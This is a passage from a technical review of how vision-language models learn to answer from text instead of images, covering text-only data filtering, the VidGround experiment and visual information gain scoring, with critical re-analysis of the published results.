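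One version of the model trained with the pictures, another with blank grey canvases in their place, and a third with the pictures and captions that often contained the answer. From the caption alone, a model could answer 58.0% of the questions about scenes with eight points and 44.5% of those about scenes with twelve. The questions, reward rule and number of training steps were the same in all three conditions.

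The table shows accuracy after 30 steps, averaged over three runs, when the models received only the picture and the question. The test scenes had twenty points, more than any scene in training. The second task names a point and asks for a coordinate. A model must answer correctly for two pictures in which that coordinate differs.

| Training input | Finding the point | Reading a named point |
|---|---|---|
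| No further training | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Picture | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| Picture and caption | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Grey canvas | 39.5% | 77.2% |

Adding captions to the training examples cut the gain in finding the point from 32.3 points to 12.0, although both versions ended training with nearly perfect accuracy on their training questions. Ye and colleagues changed nothing else, so the captions caused the difference. Even when tested with captions, the caption-trained models reached at most 65.5%, below every model trained on pictures alone, so the missing captions at test time don't explain the smaller gain.

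The result is better evidence that these examples waste training than that they override the model's use of the image, because the caption-trained models still improved at using the picture, though by much less. A long caption that states the answer reveals it more obviously than the hints in ordinary questions do, so ordinary data may not reduce the improvement by the same amount.

Another comparison suggests that ordinary examples can be fairly harmless. When Ye and colleagues mixed one third coordinate questions with two thirds ordinary ones, accuracy at finding the point rose by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for coordinate questions alone. The mixed run included only a third as many coordinate questions. When the unmixed run had seen that many, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 74.5% for the mixed run. The model still learned to use the image with ordinary questions mixed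 in, but each figure comes from a single run, and many of the ordinary questions also needed their images, so this is not a clean test of text-solvable examples.

Training without images doesn't always teach a model to ignore them. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, with grey canvases in place of the diagrams, then tested it with the real diagrams. It gained 12.5 points, about half of the 23.8 gained by a model trained with the diagrams. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on grey canvases gained nearly four fifths as much as one trained with the diagrams. Learning the required answer format explains little of this, since the smaller model still made about half the gain on questions where it had already given a readable answer before training.

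These gains nearly vanished when the diagrams were missing at test time. The models had become better at solving problems with diagrams without learning from diagrams, perhaps because better reasoning helped them use what they could already see. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar effect in geometry, where supervised fine-tuning on text alone improved perception, partly because the models learned to go back and correct their first reading of a diagram. GRPO-style training on correct answers can also help perception. In *GRPO-CARE* (2025), it improved video models' perception more than their reasoning.

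The results were less reassuring when Ye and colleagues trained for longer, running GRPO for 400 steps on Geometry3K with the real diagrams. Benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy on the task with named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This is direct evidence that a model can lose some visual skill while its benchmark score improves. It doesn't show that text-solvable questions caused the loss, because the researchers didn't do a matching run on data without them.

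### Chen and Li on instruction tuning

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, followed LLaVA-1.5 7B through supervised fine-tuning and measured how much better it became at predicting the correct answers with and without the image. If $p_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $p$ the model during it, the two gains are

$$R = \log \frac{p(a \mid x, q)}{p_0(a \mid x, q)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}$$

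with $x$ for the image and $q$ for the question. $R$ and $B$ rose almost together, and Chen and Li conclude that text was driving the improvement.

That conclusion goes further than the curves do. Subtracting $B$ from $R$ gives the change in how much the image helps:

$$R - B = \log\frac{p(a \mid x, q)}{p(a \mid q)} - \log\frac{p_0(a \mid x, q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}$$

If the gains are equal, the image multiplies the probability of the correct answer by the same factor as it did before fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises that probability from 1% to 10% without the image and from 9% to 90% with it. Both rise tenfold, so $R = B$, but the model depends heavily on the image. Learning how a dataset phrases its answers could produce this pattern.

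Their results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, are more worrying. For preferred answers, the text-only gain overtook the gain with the image, so the image helped less than before. The gap between the two curves was wider in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B than in LLaVA-1.5, which Chen and Li interpret as the newer model relying less on text.

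They also changed the training, which provides stronger evidence than the curves. For supervised fine-tuning, they added a penalty proportional to $|B|$, which keeps the model's text-only predictions close to where they started. For DPO, they penalised increases in $B$. Human annotators then counted errors in the models' descriptions of 100 photographs. The penalty reduced the count from 155 to 121 after supervised fine-tuning and from 137 to 83 after DPO, without making the descriptions shorter. On ordinary benchmarks, the fine-tuning penalty produced mostly small gains, and a few scores fell slightly.

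Because the data stayed the same in these comparisons, they show that limiting text-only learning can make a model's descriptions more accurate, but not that text-solvable examples caused the inaccuracy. Chen and Li attribute it to the training objective instead, and they report as evidence that the penalty still helped after they added 160,000 human-written captions. But the original examples remained in that mixture, so the test cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The gradient argument suggests that both matter, because a correct answer lowers the loss whether the model gets it from the image or the text, and the examples determine how often the text is enough.

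### When a prior should win

A Bayesian would object that a model is supposed to use its expectations. The correct way to combine a prior with an image is to multiply the prior odds by how much better the image fits one answer than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{green} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{yellow} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{yellow})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{green})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{yellow})}$$

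For the bananas, the prior odds of green to yellow are 1 to 9. If a blurred photograph is three times as likely to come from a green banana as from a yellow one, the odds become 1 to 3. "Yellow" is still the better answer, with a probability of 75%, and a model that answered "green" would be giving the photograph too much weight. If a sharp photograph is a thousand times as likely to come from a green banana, the odds become about 111 to 1 in favour of green.

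Cross-entropy pushes a model to combine evidence from the image and the question, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones given both. However, *Gradient Starvation* notes that neglecting weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data.

Answering from priors is reasonable for blurred photographs and for priors that hold outside the training set. But when a sharp photograph shows a plainly green banana, the Bayesian answer is "green", so priors don't justify a model's answer of "yellow". Such a model either hasn't learned enough about how to interpret the image or gives it too little weight. A weak visual signal in training could cause either problem.

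The defence also does not cover a prior that the model learned from one dataset's wording. Some of these priors seem unnecessary even for accuracy on familiar kinds of questions, since Shin and colleagues suppressed the text shortcut in video models and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning.

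## Removing the examples a model can answer without the image

The most direct remedy is to delete text-solvable examples before training. Text-only filtering uses a *judge*, a model that tries to answer every question without its image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one or more judges.
2. Give the judge the question and any answer options, but not the image.
3. Ask the question $k$ times, with the options in a different order each time.
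4. Discard the example if at least $t$ of the $k$ answers are correct.

Published filters differ at every step, which affects how many text-solvable examples they miss and how many useful ones they remove.

### Attempts and thresholds

If the judge is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the filter discards an example with probability

$$P(\text{discard}) = \sum_{j=t}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

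A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 questions with four options each. The text reveals the answer to 30,000 of them, and the judge gets 80% of these right. The other 70,000 need the image, and the judge gets 25% of them right by chance.

| Rule for discarding | Examples removed | Removed examples that need the image | Text-solvable share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, correct | 41,500 | 17,500 | 10.3% |
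| Three attempts, all correct | 16,454 | 1,094 | 17.5% |
| Three attempts, at least two correct | 37,818 | 10,938 | 5.0% |
| Three attempts, at least one correct | 70,229 | 40,469 | 0.8% |

When the filter discards every example a model answers correctly without the image in a single attempt, 42% of the discarded examples are ones the developer wanted to keep. Requiring three correct answers out of three nearly eliminates these mistaken discards, but leaves almost half of the text-solvable examples in the dataset. A majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single attempt, but takes three times as much compute.

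The table assumes that attempts are independent. A judge that always repeated its answer would remove the same 41,500 examples under all four rules. Gemini-3.1-Pro comes close, with 97% agreement across option orders. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less consistent. With ten of its attempts at each video question in Video-R1-260K, a filter requiring at least one correct answer would discard about ten times as many questions as one requiring all ten to be correct.

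Shin and colleagues used the three-out-of-three rule so that lucky guesses would rarely count. It removed only 10.4% of their examples, leaving 56,922 of 63,526, and their models still learned to answer from the text after training on the rest.

### Choosing the judge

A strong judge finds more text-solvable examples, but a model with less knowledge might need the image for some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest including the model about to be trained among the judges, because the questions it can already answer from text are the most likely to reinforce its shortcuts.

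The main experiment used only GPT-5-mini, with one attempt per question, to choose training data for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two models often succeed on different questions. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 54% of the questions that the filter discarded and passed about 15% of those it kept. Some of these results were luck, but the filter clearly did not match what Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer from text alone.

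Using several judges catches more text-solvable examples, and the rule for combining their results matters as much as the number of attempts. If three judges each guess once at a four-option question, at least one will be right 58% of the time, but two or more only 16% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues report the share of questions their five models flagged alongside the share that uniform guessing would flag. This comparison would be useful for any filter.

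The format of the questions matters too. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a study of why models get questions about pictured things wrong, first removed yes/no questions and questions that offered a choice with "or". It then discarded any remaining question that at least one of its models answered correctly without the image. Such a strict rule would normally discard many good questions because a model happened to guess correctly, but a model can rarely guess the answers to the open-ended questions that were left.

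### What the judge receives instead of the image

If a judge model refuses to answer a question without the image, the filter treats the question as needing the image and keeps it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals on VideoMME showed that this can hide many text-solvable questions. By default, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for the most likely answer based on knowledge and common sense. For models that tend to refuse, they add that the video is unavailable and that the model must guess.

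*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which a model writes new questions and then tries to answer each one four times without the image. For these attempts, the model is told that it cannot see the image and should guess from the wording.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* replaces the image with a plain white canvas and leaves the question unchanged. This keeps the input in the usual format, but the model may describe a picture that isn't there. Models can also score differently when they answer as if they had an image than when they treat the image as missing and guess.

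*See2Think* (2026) also gives the answering model a caption. One model describes everything relevant in the image without answering the question. A second model then tries the question five times using only the caption, and the filter discards the example if at least three answers are correct. This removes many examples that do need the image. A caption that mentions a green banana makes the banana question easy, although nobody could have answered it from the question alone. The method suits a study of reasoning that is hard to put into words, such as following a path through a diagram, but it would be a poor way to find questions that can be answered from their text alone.

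### The VidGround training experiment

VidGround is the best-known test of whether text-only filtering improves a trained model. Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-5-mini could answer from the text alone, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the remaining 181,710 questions, 69.1% of Video-R1-260K. Training ran for 700 steps, with 16 frames from each video and eight sampled answers per question.

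They compared their models with Video-R1, which other researchers had trained on the full dataset. They tested all the models on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and the multiple-choice part of MMVU. The last column of the table covers only the questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text alone.

| Frames | Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | Average | Average on questions GPT-5-mini failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
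| 16 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | 45.0 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 42.9 |
| 16 | Video-R1 (full data) | 56.9 | 44.7 | 54.5 | 52.0 | 41.7 |
| 16 | VidGround (filtered) | 58.7 | 47.4 | 64.2 | 56.8 | 45.2 |
| 32 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.7 | 45.4 | 62.3 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| 32 | Video-R1 (full data) | 60.2 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 43.1 |
| 32 | VidGround (filtered) | 61.5 | 48.3 | 65.8 | 58.5 | 47.6 |
| 64 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
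| 64 | Video-R1 (full data) | 61.2 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 42.9 |
| 64 | VidGround (filtered) | 63.4 | 49.4 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 47.9 |

VidGround beat the full-data model by 4.8, 4.6 and 6.2 points at 16, 32 and 64 frames. On the questions that GPT-5-mini failed, VidGround led by 3.5, 4.5 and 5.0 points. It also improved on the model it started from by 2.2 to 2.4 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that filtering helps a model benefit from extra frames, since VidGround kept improving up to 64 frames while Video-R1 got slightly worse after 32. VidGround improved by 2.7 points between 16 and 64 frames, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 2.6 without this training, so the filtered training preserved an ability that the model already had.

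They then tried stricter filters, which discarded a question if at least two of GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini-3.1-Pro could answer it. One version kept 160,837 questions and scored higher than VidGround by 0.2 points at 16 frames and 0.4 at 32. Another kept 147,850 and scored lower than VidGround by 1.1 points at 16 frames and 0.3 at 32.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest dataset had lost too much variety, but its size doesn't fit the rule they describe. The only change they state is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to answer a multiple-choice question correctly in four option orders instead of two. That is harder, so the filter should have discarded fewer questions, but it discarded about 13,000 more. It is hard to draw a lesson from differences this small without knowing what else changed.

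### Whether the filter caused the improvement

Video-R1 and VidGround differ in training procedure as well as data. Video-R1's developers gave it supervised fine-tuning on 165,000 worked examples before using GRPO, while VidGround applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues present the comparison as a test of the training data, but their full-data results are identical to the published Video-R1 model's in every column.

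The supervised stage seems to have hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probably the model that Video-R1's developers started GRPO from. It scored 51.3% on MMVU at 16 frames, compared with 60.5% for the original. Video-R1 scored 54.5% on the same test, so GRPO on the full data may have recovered some of the loss. MMVU accounts for about two thirds of VidGround's average lead at every frame count.

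If Video-R1 started from the fine-tuned version, it is fairer to compare how much each model improved during GRPO. At 16, 32 and 64 frames, VidGround's score rose by 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3 points, while Video-R1's rose by 1.1 and 0.7 points and then fell by 1.8 at 64 frames. By this measure, VidGround's advantage shrinks to 1.1, 1.7 and 4.1 points.

But on the questions that GPT-5-mini failed, the same correction leaves an advantage of 1.7, 4.7 and 4.5 points. The supervised stage explains much of the overall lead but less of the lead on questions that seem to need the video. This is some support for the filter, though the two runs may have differed in other ways, and the tables don't show the spread across repeated runs.

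Two other models, TW-GRPO and Video-RTS, were trained with GRPO but without this filter. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used other public data. Their average scores were between 0.5 and 1.8 points lower than VidGround's. At 64 frames, TW-GRPO scored slightly higher than VidGround on the questions that GPT-5-mini failed, 48.2% to 47.9%.

A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model with the same settings on four sets: the full data, the filtered data, a random subset the same size as the filtered data, and the text-solvable questions alone. The paper and its appendix report no results for the last two. An earlier project page by Zhang and colleagues, which calls the method VidFilter, lists a training set of the 81,361 text-solvable questions but gives no results for it.

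That page described the improvement as up to 3%. It also included a fourth benchmark, VideoTT, which the later paper leaves out. On the VideoTT questions that needed the video, the filtered model scored 37.9% and Video-R1 scored 38.0%.

The random subset may matter less than it appears to. VidGround trained for 700 steps on eight processors, with one question on each, so it can have seen at most 5,600 questions, about 3% of the filtered set. At that length, cutting the dataset from 263,071 to 181,710 questions would change which questions the model was likely to see, but not how much it trained. However, the appendix also describes the run as a full pass through the data, which would take far more steps.

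Filtering probably also makes the remaining questions harder on average. A question that GPT-5-mini can answer without the video is probably easy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the video, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from a question when all eight sampled answers are correct. Discarding such questions could therefore speed up learning even if it didn't make the model use the video more.

Gholami, Chandhok and colleagues (2026) show in *DISCOVER* that selecting questions by difficulty alone can make a large difference. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO on image-based questions from the ViRL39K collection, giving priority to questions the model was likely to answer correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. With a budget of 10% of the questions, this raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by 32.4% relative to training on a random 10% for the same number of steps.

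Their method has no text-only filter, and when they audited 2,000 of the questions, they found that 24.2% could be answered from the text alone. Yet the model's gains were similar on these questions and on those that needed the image. To separate the two explanations for VidGround's result, researchers could compare its filter with one that discards the same number of questions for being too easy to answer with the video.

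### A stricter filter with three judges

In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) filtered much more heavily. They drew questions about everyday photographs from five public datasets and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B assess each one 11 times. They kept only questions rated at least seven times as needing two or more connected steps of visual reasoning, which left 2,118.

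Three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then tried to answer each question twice without the image. The first two are text-only. The researchers discarded a question if any model answered it correctly both times. This left only 691 questions, 641 for training and 50 for validation.

Two thirds of the questions failed the text-only test, even after a screening designed to find questions that depend on the image. Some may have failed only because the model guessed correctly. Random guessing would flag about 18% of four-option questions and 58% of yes/no questions under this rule, but the paper doesn't report the mix of formats before the cut, so the number flagged by luck is unknown.

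The researchers trained ordinary vision-language models on the 641 questions and tested the models on SpuriVerse, a set of questions with misleading visual context. In one example, the question is whether men standing near scaffolding are assembling part of a building. They are not, although the scaffolding suggests that they are.

| Model and training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
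| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 37.50% | 34.84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO with written reasoning | 47.42% | 44.52% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, supervised fine-tuning | 39.76% | 40.16% |

Strict filtering did not make ordinary training more robust here. This is unsurprising, because the misleading cues in SpuriVerse are in the images, and a text-only filter cannot detect them. The experiment also did not include a model trained on the 1,427 discarded questions or on an unfiltered sample, and such a model might have done worse.

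The same 641 questions were more useful when Ye, Li and colleagues used them to train a language model that never receives the image and has to ask a separate vision model simple factual questions about it. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model, accuracy on SpuriVerse rose from 46.29% to 53.79%. Forcing the system to collect visual facts one at a time seems to have produced an improvement that filtering could not.

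### Filters in the training of open models

Some developers of openly released models now use text-only filtering as one step among many. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes such a filter for the examples that teach the model to reason at length before answering. From the mathematics problems with images, the developers discarded any that Qwen3-30B could solve without the image and without extended reasoning.

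The report describes no such filter for the other visual questions in that stage, or for the 1.2 million examples used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It also doesn't give the number of problems removed or compare models trained with and without the filter, so the filter's use in a leading open model shows only that the developers thought it worthwhile.

A third of Qwen3-VL's supervised examples have no image, and a later stage trains the smaller models' language components on text alone, so the developers clearly don't regard text as harmful in itself. They say this later stage also improved reasoning on visual tasks. An example with no image can teach knowledge or reasoning without teaching the model to ignore images.

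In *Data Metabolism*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction when building a model called Capybara-VL-7B. They work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and are separate from the VidGround researchers. They started with more than 38 million examples from over 200 sources and used three language models, with several attempts each, to find questions that didn't need their images. They removed the images from 70% of these, leaving text-only examples.

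Capybara-VL-7B had the best score among models under 10 billion parameters on 15 of 18 measures. But its developers also removed duplicates, rewrote answers and added large amounts of new data, so it is unclear from the scores how much removing the examples answerable without the image contributed.

Other filters remove text-solvable examples by accident. When filtering data for reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-VL developers sampled 16 answers to each question with the image present and dropped questions the model got right more than 90% of the time. This would usually remove questions the model could reliably answer from the wording alone, along with questions that were easy to answer from the picture.

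### What filtering discards and what it leaves behind

The made-up example showed how a filter can discard questions that need the image when the judge guesses correctly. Korkut and colleagues tried to measure this loss on two benchmarks about traffic accidents, MM-AU and VRU-Accident. One filter, LLM-Inspector, discarded a question if more than one of four language models answered it correctly. The other, B-Clean, discarded a question if either of two vision-language models answered it correctly without the video. They compared both filters with a graded score that also accounts for how much the video helps.

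LLaVA-OneVision, which was not used for the filtering, then answered the remaining questions. The text-only figures below are the chance level plus the published margin over chance.

| Benchmark and filter | Questions kept | Accuracy with video | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, no filter | 2,453 | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| MM-AU, LLM-Inspector | 1,252 | 31.8% | 31.5% |
| MM-AU, B-Clean | 701 | 23.5% | 15.0% |
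| MM-AU, graded score | 836 | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| VRU-Accident, no filter | 6,000 | 63.0% | 50.1% |
| VRU-Accident, LLM-Inspector | 3,926 | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| VRU-Accident, B-Clean | 2,709 | 52.4% | 21.8% |
| VRU-Accident, graded score | 4,088 | 69.3% | 43.8% |

Korkut and colleagues report that after B-Clean the visual gain was −19.91 points on MM-AU and −10.65 on VRU-Accident, and conclude that its all-or-nothing rule removes visually useful questions. But subtracting text-only accuracy from video accuracy in their figures gives gains of +8.6 points on MM-AU and +30.6 on VRU-Accident, higher than for either of the other filters. The published −10.65 equals the fall in video accuracy from 63.03% to 52.38%, so the table seems to mix up visual gain with the change in video accuracy.

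B-Clean probably still discards many useful questions. If both its judges guessed at random, it would remove 36% of the five-option questions in MM-AU and 44% of the four-option questions in VRU-Accident. This study doesn't measure the loss. The large visual gain doesn't prove that B-Clean chose well either, because keeping only questions that models get wrong without the video is bound to lower text-only accuracy for similar models.

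After B-Clean, text-only accuracy was below chance on both benchmarks, where chance is 20% for MM-AU and 25% for VRU-Accident. Shin and colleagues' base model also scored below chance on their filtered test questions. Accuracy drops below chance because the filter keeps questions whose most plausible answer is wrong.

In an extreme case, filtering could create a new shortcut. If a judge always answers "yellow" on the made-up set of 900 yellow and 100 green bananas, the filter discards every yellow banana and keeps every green one. A model trained on the remaining photographs could then answer "green" every time without using the image. No real dataset is this uniform, but whenever a judge predictably favours one answer, filtering makes that answer less likely to be correct in the remaining data.

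Filtering also tends to concentrate errors. If the answer key is wrong, or the image doesn't contain the answer, the judge will usually fail and the filter will keep the example. The exceptions are errors that match the obvious guess. Suppose 5,000 of the 70,000 examples needing the image in the first made-up dataset had wrong answers in the key. With a single attempt, about 3,750 would remain after filtering, and their share of the data would rise from 5% to 6.4%. Dong and colleagues look for mislabelled examples by checking whether adding the image makes the recorded answer harder to predict, which a text-only filter cannot do.

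Developers can use a second filter to remove faulty examples. *UniVLR* (2026), a method for training models to reason with internal visual representations, first discards questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B can answer from the question and image without any intermediate steps. It then gives a stronger model the worked visual steps as well and discards any question that this model still gets wrong, assuming the question is faulty. About 21,500 examples remain. The Qwen3-VL developers likewise dropped reinforcement learning questions if all 16 sampled answers were wrong. This approach also removes some sound questions that are too hard for current models, and neither source reports how many of the removed questions were faulty.

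Knowledge-heavy questions are at risk for the opposite reason, since a strong judge may answer a good question from memory. For example, GPT-5-mini might do this with a question about a symptom visible in a medical video, even if the question would teach a smaller model something new. Filtering out too many such questions should lower scores on academic benchmarks, but VidGround improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.0 points on MMVU at 64 frames and by 2.0 points on MMMU, whose questions are about still images. It also did slightly better on two general image benchmarks. Any loss of knowledge was too small to cancel the benefits of training, although a model trained on the full data from the same starting point might have gained more.

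Heavy filtering can also narrow the range of tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues rated every question in FineVision for formatting, relevance, how much it depends on the image and how well it matches the image. They found that models generalised best when the training data kept the breadth of the collection instead of being filtered aggressively by these ratings. Because the ratings cover more than dependence on the image, the result is more a warning about discarding data in general than a test of removing questions that can be answered from the text alone.

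## Scoring how much the image helps, for each example and each word

A text-only filter either keeps a question or discards it. Suppose a model correctly guesses the answers to two questions from their wording alone. Seeing the image raises its confidence in the first answer from 40% to 95%, but leaves its confidence in the second at 95%. The filter discards both questions, even though the image helps with the first. A graded score measures how much the image changes the model's prediction, so developers can rank examples and choose a cutoff. They can also score single words. In the answer "The cat is white", for example, "white" may be the only word that depends on the image.

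### Visual information gain

Lee and Hwang call their score *visual information gain* (VIG). It is a model's loss on the correct answer without the image, minus its loss with the image. For an answer with words $a_1, \dots, a_T$ to a question $q$ about an image $x$, each loss is an average over the words, so VIG is one too:

$$\mathrm{VIG} = \mathcal{L}(a \mid q) - \mathcal{L}(a \mid x, q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t, \qquad g_t = \log\frac{p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, x, q)}{p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)}$$

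Here $a_{<t}$ is the words before word $t$, which the model receives both with and without the image. The gain $g_t$ is positive if the image makes the correct word more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

Suppose the question is what colour the cat is, and a model gives the words of the correct answer these made-up probabilities:

| Word | Without the image | With the image | Gain |
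|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| cat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| white | 0.025 | 0.90 | 3.58 |

The VIG is 3.58 divided by four, or about 0.90. All of it comes from "white", which the image makes 36 times as likely. These gains are realistic, since Lee and Hwang found gains of 3.59 for "white", 5.99 for "lying" and 0.03 for "the" in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data.

VIG is an average, so it depends on the length of the answer. The single word "White" would score 3.58, while an eight-word answer with four more predictable words would score 0.45. Long answers should therefore collect in the middle of the ranking, and Lee and Hwang's token counts for LLaVA-1.5 7B suggest that they do. Answers average about 46 tokens in the top 30% of examples, 171 in the middle 40% and 40 in the bottom 30%.

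VIG is closely related to the information $I(A; V \mid Q)$ that the images carry about the answers. If a model's probabilities were exactly right and every answer were one word, the average VIG would equal that information. In the made-up banana set, each yellow banana would score $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$ and each green one $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. The average is 0.325 in natural-log units, which equals the 0.47 bits given earlier. Each question about cups would score 0.69.

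Ranking by VIG can therefore create the same new shortcut as a text-only filter. Keeping the top 55% of the two sets combined would retain all the green bananas and none of the yellow ones.

### What a low score can mean

Lee and Hwang calculate the loss without the image by replacing the image with a heavily blurred copy, so the model still receives a picture in the usual format. A blur removes shapes and lettering but can leave broad areas of colour, so VIG may understate how much the picture helps with a word such as "white". They score the examples with a model that has been through alignment but not fine-tuning. This model can connect pictures with words but hasn't learned the patterns in the fine-tuning data.

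In one check, they kept a question and its answer, "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", and changed only the picture. The matching picture gave a VIG of 0.923, a picture of a cat that wasn't white gave 0.409, and a picture of a dog gave −0.520. So VIG, like Dong and colleagues' score, also falls when the recorded answer doesn't fit the image.

A low score can also mean that the scoring model couldn't use the image. Most scores were negative on GQA (questions about everyday photographs) and ScienceQA (school science questions), and Lee and Hwang conclude that these benchmarks depend more on text. But scores that are negative overall must partly reflect the model's weaknesses, because images can't carry a negative amount of information on average. Their filter also removed many examples from VQA v2, where paired images mean that the question alone can't settle the answer, possibly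 because the model's vision was too weak to get much help from the picture.

Which examples are kept also depends on the model that scores them. Lee and Hwang scored the same data with LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and kept the top 70% for each. The 7B model's scores excluded examples containing 7.4 million answer tokens, while the 13B model's excluded examples containing 29.7 million. So at least 22 million tokens, 38% of the total, belong to examples that the 7B model's scores kept and the 13B model's excluded.

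### Training on high-gain examples and words

Lee and Hwang use VIG to filter examples and then words. They rank the examples that have images by VIG and keep the top 70%. The lowest score among these becomes a threshold $\tau$. They then exclude from the training loss any word in the remaining answers with a gain below $\tau$, which is called loss masking. Those words still serve as context for the rest of the answer, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Examples without images stay in the training set unchanged.

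For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the threshold was −0.021, so the mask removed only words that the image had made less likely, which were about a quarter of those in the remaining answers. Even "the", with its gain of 0.03, stayed in the loss. For the 13B model, the threshold was 0.046, and the mask removed 58% of the words, probably including many whose likelihood the image had barely changed.

The table compares each model after ordinary training on the full data with the same model after VIG training. LLaVA-W has 60 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, and MMBench has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better for CHAIR, which is the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the picture, and for MMHal, which is the percentage of 96 answers that contain a hallucination.

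| Model | Tokens in the loss | LLaVA-W | MMBench | CV-Bench | CHAIR | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −34% | 59.0 → 61.2 | 65.5 → 66.3 | 59.2 → 62.5 | 52.9 → 47.0 | 71.3 → 62.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −79% | 72.0 → 73.5 | 67.5 → 68.7 | 60.2 → 62.9 | 52.0 → 48.2 | 67.1 → 63.1 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | −35% | 64.5 → 66.7 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 60.2 → 63.9 | 28.1 → 25.7 | 71.0 → 66.1 |
| Open-Qwen2VL 2B | −41% | 63.9 → 65.2 | 78.6 → 79.7 | 69.0 → 70.0 | 29.8 → 27.7 | 64.3 → 62.6 |

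All four models improved on every benchmark, including three that the table leaves out. Most of the gains are modest, and the published tables don't show the spread across repeated runs. The largest improvement on MMHal is about eight answers.

A test with misleading text gives better evidence that the models relied more on the image. Lee and Hwang showed the models pictures from VQA v2 with descriptions that contradicted the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy rose from 32.1% with ordinary training to 42.3% with VIG training, although its accuracy without the misleading text hardly changed (77.9% and 78.2%). The 13B model's accuracy with misleading text rose from 36.8% to 42.9%, and ShareGPT4V's rose from 30.5% to 39.3%. The models trained with VIG also gave more of their attention to the image.

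VIG training didn't seem to damage LLaVA-1.5 7B's handling of text. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 51.68 to 51.35. The paper reports the same result for the 13B model, but the 13B figures on all four text benchmarks are identical to the 7B figures, before and after training, so one set is probably a copying error.

Some other methods did more to stop the models from inventing objects. LACING, which changes the model's attention mechanism, reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR score to 30.9, compared with 47.0 for VIG training. Using both reduced it to 28.1, so the two methods seem to help in partly different ways.

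### Selecting examples without masking words

To separate the two steps, Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on a random 70% of the data, on the 70% with the highest VIG, and on that same 70% with the mask.

| Training data | LLaVA-W | MMBench | CHAIR | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 59.02 | 65.46 | 52.93 | 71.25 |
| Random 70% | 56.91 | 55.97 | 54.88 | 74.49 |
| Top 70% by VIG | 58.12 | 57.56 | 50.23 | 68.14 |
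| Top 70% by VIG, with mask | 61.19 | 66.33 | 49.10 | 61.82 |

Choosing examples by VIG beat choosing them at random on all four measures. Without the mask, the selected examples reduced hallucination but scored 0.9 points below the full data on LLaVA-W and 7.9 points below it on MMBench. These results, from Lee and Hwang's table, contradict their claim that choosing by VIG also beat the full data on all four measures. The model beat the full data on every measure only with the mask.

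The size of the mask's contribution is uncertain, because the appendix gives different figures for the same experiment. There, example selection alone lowers the MMHal rate to 63.54, and the mask lowers it by less than a point more, compared with 6.3 points in the main table. The appendix also includes MM-Vet, another set of open-ended questions, on which example selection raises the score from 28.62 to 32.29 and the mask adds 0.42.

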